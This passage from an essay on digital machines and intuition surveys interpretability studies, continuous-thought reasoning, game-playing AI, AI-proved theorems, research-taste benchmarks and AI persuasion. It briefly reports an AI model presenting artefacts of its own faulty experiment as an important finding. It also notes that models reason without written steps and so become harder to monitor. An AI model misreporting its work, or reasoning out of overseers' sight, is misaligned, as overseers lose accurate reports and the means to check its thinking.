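A program then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. If it always picks the most probable, the rise from 0.67 to 0.69 makes no difference. Like a neuron, the model computes graded sums internally and produces an all-or-none output.

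Nearly all the computation between question and answer happens in the middle layer, so "computers are discrete" is a poor description of a language model at that level. The model's numbers do have gaps between them, but finer precision is hardly necessary. Engineers often round a trained model's weights to 4 bits with only a modest loss of accuracy. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values (times a scaling factor shared with other weights), fewer than the 26 synapse sizes that Bartol and colleagues could tell apart.

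### Clock arithmetic

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on clock arithmetic. In clock arithmetic, counting starts again from 0 after a fixed number, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks learned a method very different from the digit-by-digit rules schoolchildren use to add.

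As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the network turns each number into a rotation and then combines the rotations. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. Two formulas from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

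cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with these values is 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network never has to subtract 12, because 420 degrees and 60 degrees are the same direction.

To choose an answer, the network can score each number by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60 degrees. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbors, 1 and 3, score 0.87. Adding a second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30, widens the gap. On that circle 1 and 3 score −0.87, so their average over both circles is 0. The right answer still averages 1, and no wrong answer averages more than 0.5. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks Nanda and colleagues studied used between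 three and eight such circles.

The method works entirely with graded quantities and still gives exact answers. If the combined angle comes out as 70 degrees instead of 60, the best answer is still 2, because 70 is closer to 60 than to 90, the angle for 3. The gap between neighbouring answers leaves room for small errors, like the unused range of voltages in a digital circuit.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by ablation. They removed particular frequencies, each corresponding to one circle, from the networks' activity and checked how the answers changed. They also used the account to explain why the networks first memorised the sums they had seen and failed on new ones, then much later began rather suddenly to get new ones right. Measurements of the weights showed that the rotation method had been growing gradually all along, even though performance improved suddenly, and that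 the memorised answers faded later.

Other networks have learned the same method. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a network that feeds its own state back into itself, and shows by changing the weights that the frequencies matter for accuracy. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums.

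### Rough size and last digit

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found clock-like rotations in three mid-sized large language models that learned arithmetic from text, even though their training was not designed to produce them. The models represent a number by a helix, a curve shaped like a corkscrew. As IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes it, the position around the helix repeats every 10 numbers to represent the last digit and every 2 to represent whether the number is odd or even, while the position along it grows with the number. To test this, the researchers altered a model's activity to match another number's helix, and the model's answer changed accordingly.

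*A geometric calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of language models, describes how one model adds 6 and 8. The model does the sum in parallel on circles of different lengths. On a circle of length 5, 6 and 8 fall at 1 and 3, which add to 4. On a circle of length 10, the sum is also 4, since 14 is 4 past 10. Goodfire tested the circles by pushing the model's activity along all of them at once.

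The numbers 4, 14 and 24 occupy the same positions on circles of length 2, 5 and 10, so the model also needs longer circles or a rough estimate of the sum to tell them apart.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found such a division of labour in a 2025 study of that model. Its summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes two paths that work at the same time when Claude adds two numbers. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, suppose the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97. The second path gives a last digit of 5, which leaves only 95.

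The second path works more like a lookup table than a calculation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature (a pattern of activity that researchers can isolate) that becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The same study tested a different circuit, which finds opposites in several languages, by replacing one part at a time. When the part for "opposite" was replaced with one for "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another, the answers changed as expected. These results support the general method, but they don't directly test the account of addition.

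When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation resembles what people write about addition, not the computation Claude performed. If a person added by a process they couldn't describe correctly, it would count as intuition, so a network may use intuition even for a sum with an exact answer.

### Variables in a language model

Claude's feature for 6 and 9 applies only to numbers, but symbol manipulation requires rules that hold whatever the symbols stand for. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights.

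The researchers gave the model two complete examples of a pattern and a third without its last word. A prompt might contain "lamp fork lamp", then "river seven river", and then "cloud button". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "cloud". If the examples had followed ABB, it should be "button". The researchers chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on which words usually occur together. The model answered correctly 95 per cent of the time.

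The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. A head compares a list of numbers for the current word with a list for each earlier word, and takes more information from the words that match better. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head, which act one after another:

1. In early layers, some heads match the last word of each example with the same word earlier in that example. They pass on where the match was, not which word it was. A match with the first word amounts to the variable A, and a match with the second to B.
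2. In middle layers, other heads gather the variables that ended the earlier examples and predict that the same variable comes next, in this case A.
3. In late layers, a third group finds the word that plays the role of A in the unfinished example, which is "cloud".

Programmers know the last step as dereferencing, or using a variable to fetch the value stored under it.

To test whether the early heads represent roles, the researchers compared prompts in which the same word has different roles. "Lamp fork lamp" and "fork lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but the last word is A in the first and B in the second. They ran the model on one prompt and copied its activity at the last word into a run on the other. The model's preference moved towards the answer for the pattern the activity came from, which would not have happened if the activity represented only the word "lamp".

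They also removed the heads with the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero as they did so. They had to remove almost all the heads with little effect from the same layers to do the same damage. The heads with the largest effects are therefore necessary for the correct answer, as well as able to change the answer.

These variables are not perfectly abstract. The activity was most similar for words in the same role, but it also contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model only approximates the three-step procedure, and suggested that the traces might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. People also reason better about some subjects than others, so human reasoning might also be approximate symbol manipulation. Smolensky would have expected such variables, which behave almost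 like symbols but consist of graded activity that depends somewhat on context.

### Where the variables come from

Transformers might develop variables because attention makes it easy to compare words. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training small networks from scratch on similar patterns. They measured how far each network relied on roles with a simple intervention. They calculated the average activity at the last word of an example when that word was A, and again when it was B. Then they subtracted one average and added the other:

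new activity = old activity − average for A + average for B.

Suppose the average activity is (2, 1) for words in role A and (0, 3) for words in role B. The change then turns the activity (2.3, 0.8) of a word in role A into (0.3, 2.8). The word keeps its deviation of (0.3, −0.2) from the average, and only its role changes. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this change makes the network give the other pattern's answer.

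The variety of the training data made the difference.

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 words | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Every word always in the same role | near 0% |

The most interesting networks, those with a vocabulary of 100 words and two patterns, solved new problems of the same type using simpler statistics, with almost no sign of variables. When Li and Webb trained these networks well past that point, the flip rate rose sharply, a change the researchers could not have detected from correct answers alone.

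The type of network mattered much less. One at a time, Li and Webb removed three features of transformers that seemed useful for handling symbols, and flip rates stayed at about 90 per cent or higher. The mechanism's signature appeared even in multilayer perceptrons, plain layered networks without attention. The last step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity assumed that a network would have to be wired as a symbol system. These results weaken that step, because ordinary networks can become something like a symbol system by learning from varied examples. Yang and colleagues still saw their own results as partly vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network solves the task with a form of symbol processing.

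Li and Webb's transformers also completed the task differently from Llama. They held the two words of the unfinished example in separate sets of directions, or subspaces, one for each role, and rotated these depending on the pattern so that the output layer could read the right word. Tian and colleagues found something similar in monkeys. When the monkeys reversed a sequence in their heads, the remembered items moved from one subspace to another.

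### Reasoning in states instead of words

Language models solve many problems better if they first write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain of thought. Each step must pass through the discrete top layer. The model can still use its earlier internal activity, but only the chosen token returns from the end of the network to the beginning. In December 2024 Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, introduced Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which skips choosing a token and feeds the final list of numbers straight back in as the next input. They trained it first on written steps, then replaced more of them with continuous states at each stage.

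A state can represent several possibilities at once because it does not have to match any one word. Suppose a model represents the three doors of a maze as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives some weight to each door. A model that had to name one door at this point would name the first, which has the most weight. If the first and third doors lead to dead ends and the second leads to the exit, that model would get stuck, but a model that keeps the mixed state can shift all the weight to the second door at the next step.

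Hao and colleagues reported something like this in puzzles with invented categories, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus". In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories, and the model had to find which of them led to the answer. After one continuous state, it gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows only from a different category, "grimpus". They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a tree one level at a time.

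They used GPT-2 for these tests, with the following percentages of correct answers.

| Method | School arithmetic | Category puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Steps in words | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Continuous states | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Pause tokens instead of states | 24.1 | 96.6 |

The models did better with continuous states than with words on the puzzles, and worse on arithmetic. The models in the last row went through the same stages of training, but with identical pause tokens in place of the continuous states. They did almost as well on the puzzles, so the training rather than the states may account for most of the improvement.

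Two studies in 2026 confirmed this suspicion. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the continuous states from Coconut models that had started from ordinary language models. Accuracy on the puzzles fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated at the first continuous state, so these models had apparently found a shortcut from the question to the answer and then merely retained it.

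By contrast, small models that learned to use continuous states from the beginning relied on them. Without the states, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. Its states also showed signs of holding several candidates at once. Lengthening the list of numbers that makes up each state helped these models more than adding layers did. That makes sense if the candidates share one list, because they interfere with one another when it is too short, as fillers do in an overloaded tensor product.

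Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested a method that feeds an ordinary language model a weighted blend of words without retraining it. The model soon processed the blend as if it were just the most probable word. The blends were rarely weighted evenly to begin with, and on average they were about as uncertain as a 96 to 4 split between two words.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found that models with pause tokens show the same search-like pattern as Coconut, although these models never feed a state back. Removing Coconut's continuous states lowered its accuracy on the puzzles only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, but lowered its accuracy in arithmetic from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent. Coconut thus relies heavily on these states for arithmetic and hardly at all for the puzzles. They also found a smaller drop in arithmetic, from 41.8 to 25.6 per cent,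 in CODI, a related method. CODI trains a model to match the internal states of another model that reasons in words (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

These results support Brette's criticism of neural codes. Researchers could read a search from Coconut's states, but the model did not need those states to solve the puzzles. Holding several candidates at once does not require continuity either, since an ordinary program can keep a list of open branches and extend each in turn.

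Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text. Language models do not need a method like Coconut to do this, because they all work with graded numbers between one token and the next. In September 2026, press reports described a new technique in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reece's *Astra* (2026) summarised the technique as running information through the same block of the network several times. OpenAI disputed the reporting, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026).

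### From networks to brains

The networks that add numbers using circles and the networks that handle variables are evidence that rule-like behaviour does not need discrete machinery at every level. They run on digital hardware, but their rules appear in the graded activity of the simulated network, and no programmer wrote them. They are also evidence that continuous processing can support more than intuition, because their graded activity produces exact sums and correct inferences about patterns.

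Finding a mechanism in a network does not show that brains reason in the same way. Networks that learn the same task can end up with different mechanisms. The work on clock arithmetic showed this, and Llama handles variables differently from Li and Webb's small transformers. If two transformers can differ this much, a brain can differ from both. Brains also have noisy synapses, communicate mostly by spikes, and learn from far less text than a language model does. A mechanism found in a network is still a good hypothesis about the brain, and it is precise enough to test.

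Researchers could try Li and Webb's intervention on the monkeys that remember sequences of places. They would have to swap the activity for two remembered places between their subspaces, without changing anything else, and see whether the monkey then touched the places in the opposite order. Experimenters have pushed activity along a line attractor in mice, but swapping two items would require much finer control over many more neurons.

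## Comparisons of humans and machines on logical and intuitive tasks

If digital hardware ruled out intuition, digital machines should have done well at logic from the start and kept failing at tasks that people solve by intuition. The historical record is a good test of this prediction because every machine in it, from a 1967 chess program to the language models of 2026, ran on digital hardware, and only the programs, their training and the computing power changed.

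### Chess and Go

Dreyfus used chess as an example of a skill that does not consist of following rules. According to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), he wrote in *What Computers Can't Do* that a program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and that no program available in 1965 could beat an amateur. In 1967 a group organised by Papert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology challenged him to play Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack VI. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, as the game record in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)* confirms.

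Papert wrote that the machine had "effortlessly defeated" Dreyfus. Herbert Simon, who watched the game, remembered it as "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers" (quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki). Simon's description is probably fairer. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and *MacHack Attack* reports that the program drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, which gave it a provisional rating of 1239, the level of a weak club player. The game showed that a computer could beat an amateur, but it didn't show how computers would do against experts.

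In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so people who considered chess intuitive could say that it had won by calculation rather than intuition. Go seemed harder to win this way. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, so two moves by each side can produce about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go also has no simple measure of who is ahead, like the count of pieces in chess, and strong players often say that a position feels right without being able to explain why.

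AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. It combined a search with two trained networks, one that suggested promising moves and one that estimated the chance of winning from a position. In the second game, it made a move that commentators at first took for a mistake and later admired. The program estimated that a human player would choose this move about one time in 10,000. Lee said the move had persuaded him that AlphaGo was creative.

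A less famous result is more relevant to intuition. DeepMind's researchers also tested the move-suggesting network without any search, so it processed the board only once before each move. It won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program that simulated 100,000 continuations before every move. People call it intuition when a Go player chooses a strong move at a glance, with no steps to report.

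### Language models that made people's mistakes

Early language models were bad at logic, although they ran on hardware that carries out logical operations almost perfectly. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, such as Tom Cruise's mother, and it answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the celebrity, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. Models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they could not reliably reverse facts they had learned in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have recognised this as a failure of systematicity.

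The models also made errors that psychologists associate with human intuition. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested OpenAI's models for these in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT* (2023). Some of their problems had the same structure as the bat and the ball but different contents. Others were questions with a false assumption, like the well-known one about how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. (It was Noah.)

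The earliest and smallest models mostly gave answers that missed the point. As the models grew, they increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer, as people do. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly gave the right answer. They often wrote out their reasoning first, but remained accurate when Hagendorff and colleagues prevented them from doing so. Their immediate answers had become logical, like those of the people in Bago and De Neys's experiments who solved such problems within three seconds.

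The newer models were probably trained on many more puzzles of this type, so the results do not show that they had become better at logic in general. But the argument from continuity implies that digital machines should start with logic and never reach intuition, whereas these models went through a stage of human-like intuitive errors before they got the logic right.

### What machines proved in 2026

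By 2026 machines were clearly good at logic. In May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square, for instance, give four such pairs. He conjectured that the largest number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements in which the number grows faster than he conjectured. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and describes it as innovative because it used ideas from a distant part of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

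A larger result followed in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, treating a fluid as a continuous medium rather than a collection of molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

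An OpenAI system proved that a fluid's speed can grow without limit while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth force. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and grows long and thin, while its centre shrinks and speeds up. The hard part was making the speed grow through the fluid's own motion instead of an infinite outside force. Several terms in the equations have to become enormous and cancel almost exactly, leaving a smooth force.

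OpenAI assigned the problem to groups of AI agents and asked different groups to prove opposite answers. Its researchers later used another program to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents succeeded 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

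According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents used a general strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed. It builds a solution from an infinite series of layers, each well-behaved, that together produce infinite speed. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's own results, the combined force was not smooth, an obstacle the AI system overcame. Shortly before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI models to solve a closely related problem, and they and OpenAI disagree about how much OpenAI benefited from their work.

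In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles like the following. Three variables x, y and z can each take a value from 0 to 4, with counting starting again after 4, and there are three rules:

y = x + 1, z = y + 2, x = z + 2.

If x is 0, then y is 1 and z is 3, and the last rule gives x = 5, which is the same as 0, so all three rules hold. If the last rule were x = z + 1 instead, going once round the loop would add 4 and not return to the starting value, so at least one rule would always fail.

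In such puzzles, the value of one variable in a rule determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find by trying each value of one variable and following the rules to get the others. Khot conjectured that the task becomes very hard when a few rules have to fail. According to his conjecture, if there are enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which hardly any can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

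Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimisation problems, the conjecture rules out any fast method that does even slightly better than a standard technique called semidefinite programming, unless every NP-hard problem has a fast solution. One such problem is splitting the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the proof of the conjecture means that no fast method can guarantee more.

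The proof comes with a Lean certificate, but a day after its release hardly any human had understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said it read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Three other computer scientists had hurried to publish a milestone of their own because of rumours that an AI proof was coming, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists many more related results, with a warning that some of those without Lean proofs "could have issues".

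### Whether finding a proof is logic

These results fit the division between logic and intuition badly, although they seem to confirm half of the argument's conclusion, that machines surpass people in logic. A Lean proof is logic in the strictest sense, since a program can check that every step follows from a rule. But finding one means choosing among possible steps. With only ten options at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. Finding a proof therefore requires ignoring nearly all of them, and mathematicians usually credit intuition when a person does this well.

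Smolensky imagined a system in which intuition proposes the steps of a proof and a rule interpreter checks them. The 2026 systems resemble this, with a language model proposing and Lean checking. Both parts run on digital hardware, but only the checker gets its reliability from following explicit rules.

The agents also searched on a scale that no person could. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, and if 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work. Some of what looks like mathematical intuition may therefore have been persistence. We can't tell from the Navier–Stokes result how good a single agent's first guess was.

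The machine's proof of a theorem about an infinitely divisible fluid does answer a cruder version of the argument from continuity, the claim that a discrete machine cannot deal with continuous things. The machine proved the theorem by manipulating a finite number of symbols, as human mathematicians do.

### Research judgement

Scientists use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth the effort. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this ability in machine learning research by giving language models and human experts eight research tasks, such as choosing the data to train a model on. Each problem was fixed in advance, but the person or model had to design the experiments and draw conclusions from them.

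The participants only described their experiments, and the same AI program carried them out for everyone, so that differences in coding skill would not distort the comparison. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

Participants scored higher the less computing they needed to match the expert's best result. If that result took the expert 40 hours of computing and a model matched it after 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

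The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by repeating the same experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to combine several changes in one experiment, while people usually made one change at a time.

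Neither the models' submissions nor the humans' were very original. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found no major component that was new to the research literature. The human submissions had none either, and most of them combined known methods.

The tasks also gave participants a clear score after each experiment, which real research often does not. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, chance could explain the drop. The experts did not attempt the harder version, so they might have done worse too.

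People have done better than machines on tests with less clearly defined goals. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement.

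In one failure of judgement, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A person with some experience would probably have suspected the set-up first. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, while a human designer made a simple one.

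In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models, none of which met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also concluded from early results on a different test that AI could not yet automate AI research.

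These findings are compatible with TasteVal. A model can choose experiments well when it can measure its progress with a numerical score, and still judge badly when it has to decide what counts as good work. The tests also use different standards. TasteVal compares a model with the best of a few experts working under the same limits, while Epoch assesses whether the work would be acceptable without corrections. A report that is excellent except for one serious error could therefore do well on TasteVal but fail Epoch's test.

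### Persuasion

Good persuaders often seem to sense what will move a particular listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI systems in almost 19,000 typed conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed the position with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

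AI moved people's views 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. It also beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, champion debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Even after they trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, the AI beat them by 4.1 points.

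In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. Talking to canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

The AI's lead came from its speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, its advantage over the trained debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, for both people and machines, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

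The AI's advantage therefore did not come from being better at sensing what listeners needed. But with speed and length equal, it still matched some of the best debaters in the world. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. That may be because the conversations were between strangers and in writing, so they could not hear or see each other. A canvasser at the door or a doctor who has known a patient for years may have advantages that this study could not measure.

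When people rated their views again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect.

### Seeing, acting and learning from experience

People know at a glance that a stack of plates is about to fall, and small children are surprised when a toy seems to pass through a wall. Machines acquired this kind of knowledge late. In 2025, researchers at Meta released IntPhys 2, a set of videos in which objects behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen. People recognised the impossible videos almost perfectly, while most of the models the researchers tested did no better than guessing. People clearly outperformed the models in this test of intuition, but those models are more than a year older than the current ones.

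A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, measures how quickly someone makes sense of an unfamiliar situation. It consists of small visual games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal and the effects of their actions by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 99.9 per cent. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of the levels.

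This is strong evidence that a digital machine can learn the rules of a new visual world about as efficiently as people do. But the games take place on a simple grid, so they do not show whether Astra could judge the weight of a suitcase or catch a glass sliding off a table.

Results from longer games are mixed. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models showed little sign of learning from experience when they repeatedly played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models won more than 90 per cent of their runs at the easiest setting of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that models had struggled to beat six months earlier. But that improvement came from newer models, not from a model learning as it played. People usually get better at a game if they play it 50 times, and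 they may still have an advantage in this kind of learning.

### Whether the tests measure intuition

Few of these tests set a time limit short enough to make people rely on intuition. The experts in TasteVal had up to five days and could write down all their reasoning, so their results reflect deliberation as well as taste. The models also had no limit on thinking between experiments, and more thinking seemed to improve Claude Opus 5.0's results, which suggests that its judgements did not depend on intuition alone.

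Tests of quick answers come closer. Examples are AlphaGo's network without search and Hagendorff and colleagues' test without written reasoning. But what counts as quick differs between people and computers.

We could avoid this problem by asking only whether machines do as well as people at tasks that people solve by intuition. Deep Blue counts by this standard, because the argument from continuity is a prediction about how well machines will perform, not how they will do it. But then a machine's victory is not evidence that it has anything like human intuition. Deep Blue plays well by searching, while AlphaGo's networks can assess a position in a single pass, and only the second method resembles what a human expert seems to do.

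### Unequal practice and unequal conditions

Machines usually get far more practice than people. In 2017 a later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any human games by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A professional who played five games a day would need almost 2,700 years to play as many. People who say that human intuition is still superior may mean that humans learn more from less practice, which is true for Go. That makes humans more efficient learners, but it doesn't mean that machines can't learn intuition.

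The choice of human opponents also matters. TasteVal compared each model's average score over several attempts with the best expert's score on each task, which favoured people. The experts could not use AI, which favoured the models. In the persuasion study, having to type put people at a disadvantage they would not have had in speech.

Papert complained in 1968 that Dreyfus always asked questions like "can computers play chess, yes or no?" He thought a sensible question had to specify which computer and how well it played. Whether machines have better judgement than people similarly depends on the task. In 2026, they are better at choosing experiments when there is a clear score, but not at recognising that a strange result comes from a mistake in the set-up.

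### What explains the results

A machine's success at a task is stronger evidence about its hardware than its failure is. Success shows that the hardware can do the task, while failure may be due to the hardware, the program, its training or the time it had. Digital programs lost at chess in 1960 and at Go until 2016, but later programs won on the same kind of hardware.

Comparisons that change one thing at a time all suggest that hardware does not explain the differences in performance. AlphaGo became stronger when its network could also search. The persuasive AI lost its lead when researchers limited its speed. Successive language models first misunderstood a puzzle, then fell for its trick, then solved it, and all ran on digital chips. The machines' poor logic in the early 2020s is also hard to explain by hardware, since their chips performed logical operations without error.

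Some kind of judgement may need continuous hardware, and machines may never acquire it. To support this, someone would have to show that a continuous machine can do something an otherwise similar digital one cannot. IBM researchers came close to making such a comparison in 2023, when they tested networks on speech recognition, an intuitive task for people. They ran the networks on an experimental chip that represents each weight by an electrical conductance, a continuous quantity. The analog chip matched the accuracy of digital hardware at spotting single words and nearly matched it at transcribing sentences. Its advantage was lower energy use.
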